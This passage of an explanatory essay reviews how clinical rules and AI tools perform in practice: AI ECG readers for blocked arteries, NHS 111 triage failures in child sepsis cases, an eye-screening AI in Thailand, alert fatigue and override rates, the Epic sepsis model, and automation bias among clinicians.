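The perfect score needs some caution because the study was retrospective and covered only one expert and one artery, which the chest leads view well. Twenty out of twenty is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 83%. Since all 53 patients had a blocked artery, the comparison cannot measure how often the expert or the program would raise a false alarm. Other ECG specialists did less well in the program's original test, which the review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* summarises. They found 73.0%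 of blockages, compared with 80.6% for the program and 32.5% for the ST-elevation criteria.

A prospective study, which enrols patients before anyone knows the outcome, gives a better idea of how an AI reader would do in practice. Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, enrolled 1,490 patients in Bolzano, Italy, who had symptoms of a heart attack but no ST elevation. They ran a commercial AI program on each patient's first ECG while doctors followed the usual guidelines. The published figures imply this table:

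| | Blocked artery | No blocked artery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 91 | 17 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 1,355 | 1,382 |
| Total | 118 | 1,372 | 1,490 |

Sensitivity was 77% (91 of the 118 patients with a blocked artery) and specificity was 99%. The 27 missed patients were 2% of everyone in the study but 23% of those with a blocked artery.

The European Society of Cardiology's press release (2026) makes the contrast between the AI and doctors look larger than it was. According to the release, the AI correctly identified 84% of cases and human readers 42%, but both figures are positive predictive values. Of the 108 patients the AI flagged, 91 (84%) had a blocked artery. Of the 283 patients doctors sent for an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, 118 (42%) had one. Doctors following the guidelines therefore found all 118 known blockages, including the 27 the AI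 missed, but they needed repeated blood tests and 165 angiograms that showed no blockage. The AI's advantage was that it could find 91 of the blockages from the first ECG. If any of the 1,207 patients ruled out by the blood tests had a blocked artery, the study would have counted them as healthy.

Other studies have been less favourable. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 812 patients with heart attacks in Porto, 679 of whom had a blocked artery. The model identified 58.9% of those 679, experienced cardiologists 59.8% and the ST-elevation criteria 54.2%. The model therefore found only about 32 more patients than the criteria did, and it raised more false alarms than the cardiologists. Alves and colleagues think that differences in patients, clinical routines and ECG recording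 may explain why earlier results were better, and they want each hospital to check the model locally before using it.

In Sweden, among 24,511 people with chest pain, the model found 52% of blockages and the criteria found 23%. Both figures are low partly because ambulances had taken the patients with obvious ECG changes straight past the emergency department. Patient selection can also make results look better. The American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* (2025) reports strong results among 1,032 patients for whom doctors had already called in the team that opens arteries. An ECG reader's sensitivity therefore means little without a description of the patients studied.

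Three of the nine researchers who wrote the Swedish study, Herman, Meyers and Smith, own shares in Powerful Medical, which makes Queen of Hearts, and Herman is its chief medical officer. They helped design the study and interpret the data, though the company did not fund it and ran the program without knowing which patients had blockages. Meyers and Herman also co-wrote the study of 53 patients. These financial interests are a good reason to give weight to the Porto figures, but they do not make the results wrong, and the evidence that the criteria miss many blockages does not depend on the program.

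When a rule measures the wrong sign, the remedy is to measure something closer to the disease, which a revised rule can do. Lindow and colleagues also tested an extended set of criteria, with more views of the heart and special provisions for patients whose ECGs are hard to read. These criteria raised the share of blockages found from 23% to 41%, but they wrongly flagged about 1,200 people, compared with 237 for the AI.

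Another way is to have doctors look for the blockage itself. In a Turkish trial of 6,007 patients, teams of cardiologists used either the usual classification or an approach that combined clinical judgement, AI reading of the ECG and bedside ultrasound. Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, report the results for patients without clear ST elevation. The combined approach found 63.7% of blockages, while the guideline's criteria for high-risk patients found 7.1%. Its specificity was lower, at 79.9% compared with 96.4%, so about one in five patients without a blockage would be sent for an urgent procedure. The comparison does not report deaths or other outcomes. The review *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* also treats it as unsettled whether earlier recognition helps patients, and guidelines still use the ST-elevation classification.

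### A decisive fact with no place in the rule

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who wrote about prediction in the 1950s, gave the classic example. A sociologist's formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are rare and there were none in the sample used to build it. The sociologist doesn't need such data, since anyone knows that people with a freshly broken leg tend to stay at home.

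An exception case is a patient with a decisive fact that the rule leaves out. If that fact is a broken leg, adding it to the rule helps the next patient with a broken leg, but not one with food poisoning or a funeral to attend. Possible exceptions are endless, so a rule can cover the common ones, but a person has to handle the rest. Meehl, though, was far from confident that clinicians recognise real exceptions well.

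William Mead was one year and 17 days old when he died in Cornwall on 14 December 2014. He had blood poisoning caused by streptococcal bacteria, following pneumonia and a lung abscess. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) reconstructs his last days. On the Friday, a GP found a temperature of about 40°C but no sign of anything serious. At around 4 pm on the Saturday, his mother Melissa rang NHS 111, where a call adviser took her through the service's triage tool, NHS Pathways. At the end of the 14-minute call, the advice was that William should have a consultation within six hours.

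By then William's temperature had dropped sharply, which in a child with a serious infection can be a warning that the body is failing. The script had a question about fever lasting three days or more, but his had lasted a day and a half, and no question covered a fall from high to low.

Other answers fell just short of what the script required. Asked whether William was fighting for every breath, his mother said no, but that his breathing was slightly more laboured. Asked whether he was limp or floppy, she said he wasn't floppy but was limp, and that his arm just flopped down when she picked it up. He had cried for 45 minutes before calming down, so "No" was the correct answer to whether he had been crying for more than an hour. She also mentioned that he was staring into space. Someone listening for signs that a child was sick could have considered these answers together, but a script that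 handles each question separately cannot add up several answers that are each almost a yes.

The script also could not use background sounds from the call. William was crying, and the investigators thought a clinician might have heard distress in it. An out-of-hours GP rang back at 6.52 pm, when William was asleep, and agreed that he should be left to sleep. His parents found him dead the next morning. The investigators concluded that he would probably have survived if any of several decisions had gone differently, and that the tool had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis".

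The same case shows that we can't assume an expert would have filled the gap, because passing an exception to a clinician helps only if the clinician knows what it means. The out-of-hours GP knew that William's temperature had fallen but did not recognise what this meant, and the panel thought that many other GPs would not have known either. Doctors at the family's practice had seen William with a cough several times since October without finding the infection.

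NHS England (2016) responded to the omission by adding a question to the script about whether a baby or toddler was severely ill with cold hands and feet. If a caller reported that a child under one was cool, cold or clammy, the minimum advice became going to an emergency department within an hour. This rule introduced a new cut-off and would not have covered William, who had turned one 16 days before the call, although the question about cold hands and feet might have. For children aged one to five, NHS England clarified the guidance on a question about confusion and set a consultation within two hours as the minimum if the answer was yes.

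The problem persisted in July 2024, when Oliver Shelley's parents rang 999. They said they feared meningitis and described vomiting, reduced consciousness and a rash that did not fade under pressure. According to the coroner's report, *Oliver Shelley* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), the adviser could not prioritise any of the symptoms listed in NHS Pathways and had to ask colleagues whether a meningitis pathway existed. Staff promised to call back within 20 minutes but took over an hour. Oliver died of meningococcal septicaemia, a form of blood poisoning. The coroner's first concern was that the tool had no sepsis pathway. The second, which NHS England (2026) repeats in its reply, was that advisers generally have no medical or nursing qualification, although their title, "emergency medical advisor", may suggest one.

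A rule can also check the right thing but reject the patient's data, as happened when Google tested an AI system in Thailand that looks for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage described earlier, in photographs of the back of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it in eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess their photographs. The AI could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

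Google had trained the system on high-quality images, and the designers made it reject any photograph below a certain standard to keep it accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected picture.

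A nurse could probably have used some of those images, but the number is unknown because nobody in these accounts compared the nurses' opinions with a specialist's. Nurses told Beede and colleagues that they were mostly comfortable judging whether disease was present but not how severe it was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." This ability is enough to identify some patients who don't need to travel, but not to run the screening.

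Refusing to judge a blurred photograph is sensible, but turning every refusal into a referral put the burden of travel on patients rather than on the people who set the image standard. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed this step: eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patients' records and referred only patients who needed it.

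The programme did well after these early difficulties. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients in nine Thai clinics. The AI detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and specificity was almost identical. Specialists still looked at every image as a safeguard.

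### Rules in conflict, and values the patient does not share

William Mead had also hit his head during the week before the call. The tool accepted only one reason for a call, so the adviser had to choose one script and chose vomiting, the main symptom his mother described. The reviewers later disagreed about whether the head injury should have come first. If the adviser had stayed with vomiting but recorded the injury, the result could have been anything from an ambulance to the same six-hour wait, depending on later answers. Both scripts were relevant, and nobody had made a measurement error.

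Conflicts are more common in patients with several diseases, because committees usually write a guideline for one disease at a time. In 2005 the American physician Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the existing guidelines to an imaginary woman of 79 with high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, arthritis and chronic lung disease. If her doctors followed them all, she would take 12 different drugs and follow a demanding diet and exercise programme. Each recommendation had a justification, but none of the guidelines addressed the total. Some treatments also work against each other. For example, common anti-inflammatory painkillers relieve arthritis but can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys.

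A computer can make a conflict between two rules harder to see by showing only one of them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada hospital with dangerously low blood pressure and set off a sepsis flag. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told another nurse, Adam Hart, to get her into a room at once, take her vital signs and begin intravenous fluids, the usual first treatment for low blood pressure in sepsis. But a patient whose kidneys have failed cannot get rid of the extra fluid, which can build up in the lungs. A rule written for kidney failure would therefore call for holding back fluids, but a flag based only on the sepsis rule does not show this.

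A second disease can also change the decision when the treatments do not directly conflict, because it changes how much the first treatment can help. Suppose that the drug from the earlier example, with a benefit of 9, a harm of 1 and a treatment threshold of 10%, delivers its benefit evenly over ten years but does its harm in the first few months. For a patient with advanced cancer who is likely to live one more year, the benefit is only 0.9, and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. A patient with a 15% probability of the first disease is then above the rule's threshold but well below the correct one, and a more accurate test for that disease would not reveal the error.

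The same problem arises with patients' values. A single treatment threshold applies one balance of benefit and harm to every patient, including those such as the violinist who would weigh them differently. Thai patients who lost a day's pay to have an eye re-examined were in a similar position, because the system's standard for images was set as if an unnecessary trip cost little.

The remedy is to make the trade-off openly. If a conflict is common and predictable, rule writers can settle it in advance, for example by having a sepsis alert check for kidney failure before it recommends a large volume of fluid. They cannot do this for every combination, because even ten common conditions produce 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three. For the rest, a clinician has to decide which treatment matters most, and ask the patient when the answer depends on what they want.

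### Faults in the rule and faults in running it

All the failures so far can be confused with a simpler one, in which a person or program applied an adequate rule badly. One can tell them apart by imagining the rule applied exactly as intended to complete and correct information. If the advice would still be wrong, the rule is at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies in the execution, and rewriting the rule may not help.

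William Mead's case involved faults in both the rule and its execution. The investigators found that the adviser had written in the notes that William was in severe pain, which his mother never said, and then recorded "No" to pain later in the call without noticing the contradiction. Answering "Yes" would have shortened the six hours to two. The adviser also failed to follow up the remark about the limp arm or pass the complex call to a clinician. These were faults of execution, but the missing question about a falling temperature was a fault of the rule that would have affected even a perfect adviser.

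The GP's examination on the Friday shows how missing data can be treated as normal. A NICE guideline sorted feverish children into green, amber and red by their symptoms and signs, and a raised heart rate counted towards amber. The GP did not measure William's. The investigators thought it would probably have been high, which would have meant amber under that guideline and, if it was high enough, red under the sepsis guideline that NICE was then drafting. Unless a rule requires a value, a sign that nobody has checked affects the result in the same way as a sign that is absent. The same happens when a computer rule treats an unrecorded allergy as no allergy.

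The triage tool let an adviser answer "Not sure" to the question about pain, but that answer led down the same route as "No". A one-year-old cannot say whether his stomach hurts, so "Not sure" was the natural answer, and the tool treated it as reassuring. The Thai system made the opposite error by referring every patient whose image was unreadable. An "unsure" option is worth having only if it leads to something different from "yes" and "no", such as a further question or a clinician.

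The way a rule is applied can also distort comparisons with alternatives. In the Swedish study, software measured the ST segment for the ST-elevation criteria, and software tends to give smaller measurements than people do. Lindow and colleagues acknowledge that human measurement would probably have found more blockages, with more false alarms, so some of the AI's lead over the criteria may have come from how the researchers applied them. Similarly, Aslanger and Aggul note that doctors apply the guideline's high-risk criteria inconsistently, so the 7.1% in the Turkish trial reflects both the criteria and the way doctors used them.

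The two sorts of fault can overlap, because the design of a rule affects how people run it. The ambulance trust that ran the 111 service told its call advisers not to deviate from the scripted questions, but also expected them to probe unclear answers. After William's death, it agreed to train them in probing and in recognising complex calls, which would have helped with the limp arm. But the 2014 script had nowhere to enter a plunge in temperature, so an adviser who learned of the child's by probing could have acted on it only by leaving the script and calling a clinician.

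## Alert fatigue and the meaning of an override

A doctor, unlike a call adviser with a script, can usually dismiss an alert in the health record with a click if they think it has missed something. Researchers call any decision to dismiss or depart from a system's advice an override. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

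The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many warnings, most of little use, pay less and less attention to them. But a doctor who reads an alert, sees that it doesn't apply to the patient and dismisses it has done nothing wrong. An override rate counts both kinds of dismissal, so it means little until we know how many of the alerts deserved to be dismissed.

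### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for a condition that 2% of its patients have, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill and the alert flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the 980 who are not ill, which is 98 people. Raising the cut-off, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 97%, gives the second column:

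| Per 1,000 patients | Original cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 29 |
| Ill patients missed | 4 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Alerts that a perfect clinician would override | 86% | 71% |

The last row matters when interpreting override rates. A clinician who made no mistakes would override 86% of the original alerts, and one who overrode only half would be acting on dozens of false alarms.

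This happens because the condition is rare, as in the hypertension example. An alert multiplies the odds that a patient is ill by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. A 2% chance of illness is odds of 1 to 49, so after an alert the odds are 8 to 49, or about one true alert for every six false ones. For half its alerts to be correct at 2%, with sensitivity still at 80%, the rule would need a specificity of more than 98%.

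An alert that is usually false can still be worth having. If treating a patient who has the disease has a benefit of 9 and treating one who doesn't has a harm of 1, treatment makes sense above a 10% probability of disease, and an alert that is right 14% of the time is above that threshold. If the alert only prompts a nurse to check the patient, a false one does even less harm. But this calculation considers each patient separately, so it leaves out how 98 false alerts affect how carefully someone reads the next one. The case against a noisy alert depends on the size of that effect.

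### Does attention wear out?

Ancker and colleagues distinguished two problems that people tend to group together as alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much in front of them to sort useful alerts from useless ones. This calls for fewer alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, and this calls for changing how alerts look.

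The study used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained almost 1.3 million reminders, for example about a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

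Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, so a clinician who would have accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference.

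The 30% figure comes from comparing different clinicians, not the same clinician on visits with few and many reminders. Causation could therefore run partly the other way. A reminder that a doctor ignores may come back at the next visit, so doctors who ignore reminders for any reason would get more of them, and more repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. The difference may be due to fatigue, but a clinician who has decided that a reminder doesn't suit a patient has little reason to change their mind three months later.

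Two other findings that Ancker and colleagues cite make overload more plausible. In a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each extra message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. In a study of warnings about warfarin, an anticoagulant, the only factor linked to overrides that reviewers judged wrong was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The warfarin finding is more relevant because it concerns bad overrides rather than overrides in general.

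There is too little evidence to tell whether doctors typically become desensitised to alerts. Only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance of one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. The other five showed no such pattern. However, an earlier trial found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

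Tiredness within a single day is a separate problem, and yearly patient totals would not reveal it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, a decision support tool built on several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 13% eight hours later.

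Use probably declined because opening the tool took time the doctors didn't have. False alarms can't explain the decline, since the advice was nearly always good and the doctors had to ask for it. They kept using the tool where it helped most, and their odds of opening it were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so the tool did not measurably speed up care. Better accuracy alone would probably not have kept these doctors using it.

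### Checking overrides one at a time

Judging whether overrides are justified requires reading the patients' records. In one large outpatient study, clinicians overrode just over half of 157,483 drug alerts on about two million prescriptions. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, the researchers classified 53% of the overrides as appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for advice based on kidney function.

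The same split is sharper among hospital patients. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts over three years, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for age-based suggestions to change a drug and 2.2% for suggestions based on kidney function. Of every 100 alerts, clinicians rightly dismissed about 44, wrongly dismissed about 29 and accepted the other 27.

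The gap between allergy and kidney alerts makes sense, because an override improves accuracy only if the clinician knows something relevant that the rule doesn't include. A clinician can ask a patient about an old entry on an allergy list and often learns that it means little. Kidney function is a laboratory result that the prescriber may not have looked at, so a kidney alert is more likely to be based on a fact the prescriber has missed.

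Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) show how allergy alerts become easy to dismiss in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. In 2023 their hospital in Alabama produced 101,492 of these alerts, an average of 11 for each patient who had any, and clinicians overrode 98.9%. Only 9.7% concerned a drug that was itself on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded allergy to morphine. The most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea, and nausea is a frequent side effect of opioids that need not involve an allergy.

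In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on the assumption that the patient tolerates the drug. The lower figure is the better guide because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The remaining 18% had received it only before then, and for some of them the earlier dose may have caused the reaction.

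Most of these overrides were probably right, but there are also signs of fatigue. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, though someone weighing each alert might be expected to hesitate more over the dangerous ones. Physicians at the hospital also said informally that they often see the alert coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The recorded reasons are therefore somewhat suspect, including the 58% in which clinicians said they would "take precautions". Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

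A smaller review, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), found an even lower share of useful alerts. It checked 382 drug alerts against the patients' records and judged 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The review selected 20 drugs whose alerts clinicians often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

### Overriding to get a better reading

Doctors in the Boston trial of blood pressure treatment overrode the alert for patients with kidney disease 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6%) and put it off until the next visit another 14.6% of the time. Samal and colleagues report that the most common reason, given 283 times, was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". The next most common were reviewing the chart and talking to the patient.

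For many patients this was the right response. The alert required an earlier high reading as well as one at the visit, but that is weak protection against a chance result. With the variation between visits found in the statin trial, a patient whose true average is 138 has a 44% chance of a high reading each time. If the record holds four earlier readings, there is a 90% chance that at least one was high, so the alert will appear at about 40% of this patient's visits. A second measurement on the day takes a few minutes and may show that there is nothing to treat.

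Other overrides involved exceptions. One doctor noted that the patient had reacted to an ACE inhibitor with angioedema, a swelling that can close the airway. Another thought a systolic pressure under 160 was acceptable for an elderly patient, in effect applying a different cut-off. Others wrote that a kidney specialist was in charge or that the patient did not have kidney disease.

An override did not always mean that the doctor ignored the advice. Doctors who received the alert placed orders in line with it 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not receive it, but they often placed those orders outside the alert. Some apparently dismissed the alert to get on with the visit and prescribed the drug later. An override rate based only on responses to the alert would miss these later orders.

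Accepting an alert is as ambiguous as overriding it. Doctors who accepted a suggested drug order signed it only 12% to 39% of the time, depending on the drug and whether it was a new prescription or a higher dose. Four signed orders appear to have been mistakes, discovered when the patient got in touch. One patient noticed losartan on their medication list and said they had never taken it, and the doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding. These doctors may not have registered the advice, because the software had ticked the order in advance and required a click to continue. That would differ from automation bias, which means following wrong advice because a system gave it.

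### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, released a program in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program uses a learned model rather than written rules, but it alerts staff when a score passes a cut-off, so most of its alerts can still be false when the condition is rare. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study from two public hospitals in Houston, cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the usual cut-off. At those rates, staff receive about seven false alerts for each true one, and the model misses two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

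The first version's use of antibiotic orders as an input may have been a flaw. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that relies on the order tends to arrive after the doctor has worked it out. Epic issued a second version in 2022 that dealt with this and could adjust itself to each hospital's past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

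Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. They set the cut-off in each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Cut-off score (0–100) | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
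|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version beat the first everywhere. At the same sensitivity, the first had a positive predictive value of only 7% to 14%. The second version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to check for sepsis). Still, at least 74% of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis.

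The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. In calculating the 60%, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour when no blood count was available, a period in which Epic advises against using the scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If these are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% there.

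The number of false alerts also depends on what one counts. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient may pass the cut-off many times. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, without adjusting it to local patients. Counting each stay once gave about six false alerts for every true one. Counting hour by hour, and checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The count per stay leaves out repeats, while the hourly count includes the same patient again for as long as the score stays high, so staff who receive one message per episode would see fewer false alerts than the hourly figure.

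Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at separating patients who were about to develop sepsis from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, its hour-by-hour score was 0.62 without muting and 0.53 with an eight-hour mute. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early alert, and muting then suppressed the alerts closer to the event. The calculation overstates the harm of muting on a ward where the first alert prompts a nurse to keep a close watch, because it doesn't account for that monitoring. On a ward where staff had dismissed the first alert, eight hours of silence could be dangerous.

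### Broken alerts and what helps

A small number of alerts can cause a large share of the interruptions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst was a notice to doctors that nobody had verified a new patient's home medications. Pharmacists and doctors share that task, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. It interrupted staff about 303,000 times in six months, and they took no action 99% of the time.

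Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and staff overrode it 98% of the time. I worry less about the wasted clicks than about the patients who really are at risk, because nurses learn to dismiss an alert that is nearly always irrelevant.

An alert can also go wrong without anyone changing it. Alerts warning staff about missing isolation precautions spiked at one hospital in April 2023, but the technical team found no error in the rule's logic. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the rule no longer fitted the way people worked. Park and colleagues' kidney alert in Oregon instead failed to appear for most of the patients who needed it, and counting overrides could not have revealed this.

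Retiring useless alerts lowers override rates. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the rate among pharmacists fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant drug alerts. But the decision isn't always up to clinicians. Mayo's reviewers traced four of the eight most persistent problem alerts to regulatory or documentation requirements, such as planning for discharge.

That fall in the override rate doesn't prove that the pharmacists paid more attention. If they accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they had always overridden, they would then accept 7 of 50. The override rate would fall from 93% to 86% even though their behaviour hadn't changed. The hospital would still have saved them 50 interruptions. To learn whether attention improved, the hospital would have to check how often pharmacists acted on correct alerts.

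Cutting repeat alerts has the most direct support, from the New York reminders and the Alabama allergy alerts, and it is easy to do when a clinician has given a lasting reason for overriding one. It is riskier when the patient's condition can change within hours, as with sepsis. A program could handle both cases by repeating an alert only when something new has happened, such as a worse laboratory result.

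A third option is to sort alerts into tiers, so that the system interrupts only for the most dangerous problems and shows the rest as a note on the screen, or not at all. The evidence for tiers here is indirect. In Alabama, an allergy alert halted the order whether the recorded reaction was itching or anaphylaxis, and clinicians overrode both kinds at almost the same rate. The reviews of overrides suggest that duplicate-drug warnings and most allergy warnings could become notes, while there is a stronger case for interrupting with kidney-related warnings, which clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss.

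## Automation bias: following advice that is wrong

Automation bias leads a clinician to follow a system's advice when the available evidence points the other way, which is the opposite mistake to wrongly dismissing an alert. Psychologists first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the original definition, in which people use a machine's cues instead of looking for information themselves.

 

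The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant because an ECG machine has wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Clinicians had many chances to make omission errors with the kidney alert in Oregon, which at first appeared for only 21% of the patients it was meant for. Nearly all the trials below test commission errors, although *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites evidence that the bias is strongest when a machine reports that a case is normal.

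### When following advice is reasonable

Clinicians cannot avoid every commission error without also rejecting some good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They disagreed with the AI 499 times and switched to its answer in 395 of those cases, ending with the right diagnosis in 379 and a wrong one in 16. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right in only 33 of 104 cases. It would be harsh to call the 16 errors bias if the clinicians could not tell those cases from the other 379.

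"Bias" fits better when a clinician had evidence against the advice, or could easily have got it, and did not use it. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, so they usually count cases in which a clinician gives a right answer, sees wrong advice and switches. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues adds the opposite case and calculates two shares:

- when the clinician was wrong and the system right, how often the clinician switched
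- when the clinician was right and the system wrong, how often the clinician stood firm

A user who followed all correct advice and rejected all wrong advice would score 100% on both measures. One who followed all advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who ignored all advice would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Some of the effect may not depend on the advice coming from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate under either label. A mistaken letter from a senior colleague might therefore mislead them in a similar way.

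### Computer-read ECGs and mammograms

In a 2012 review of the early medical evidence, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice at a rate of 6% to 11%, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would be wrong 20% of the time without advice would be wrong about 25% of the time with wrong advice.

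ECG machines have long printed their own interpretation of the trace. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of ECGs that the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The article also mentions a study of electronic prescribing, which is closer to the rule-based alerts of the previous sections, in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

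Readers of mammograms have made omission errors when using programs that mark suspicious areas on an image. When the program got a case wrong, readers missed cancers that they had caught without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how wrong advice affects radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better after wrong suggestions but still rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% after correct ones.

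### Physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

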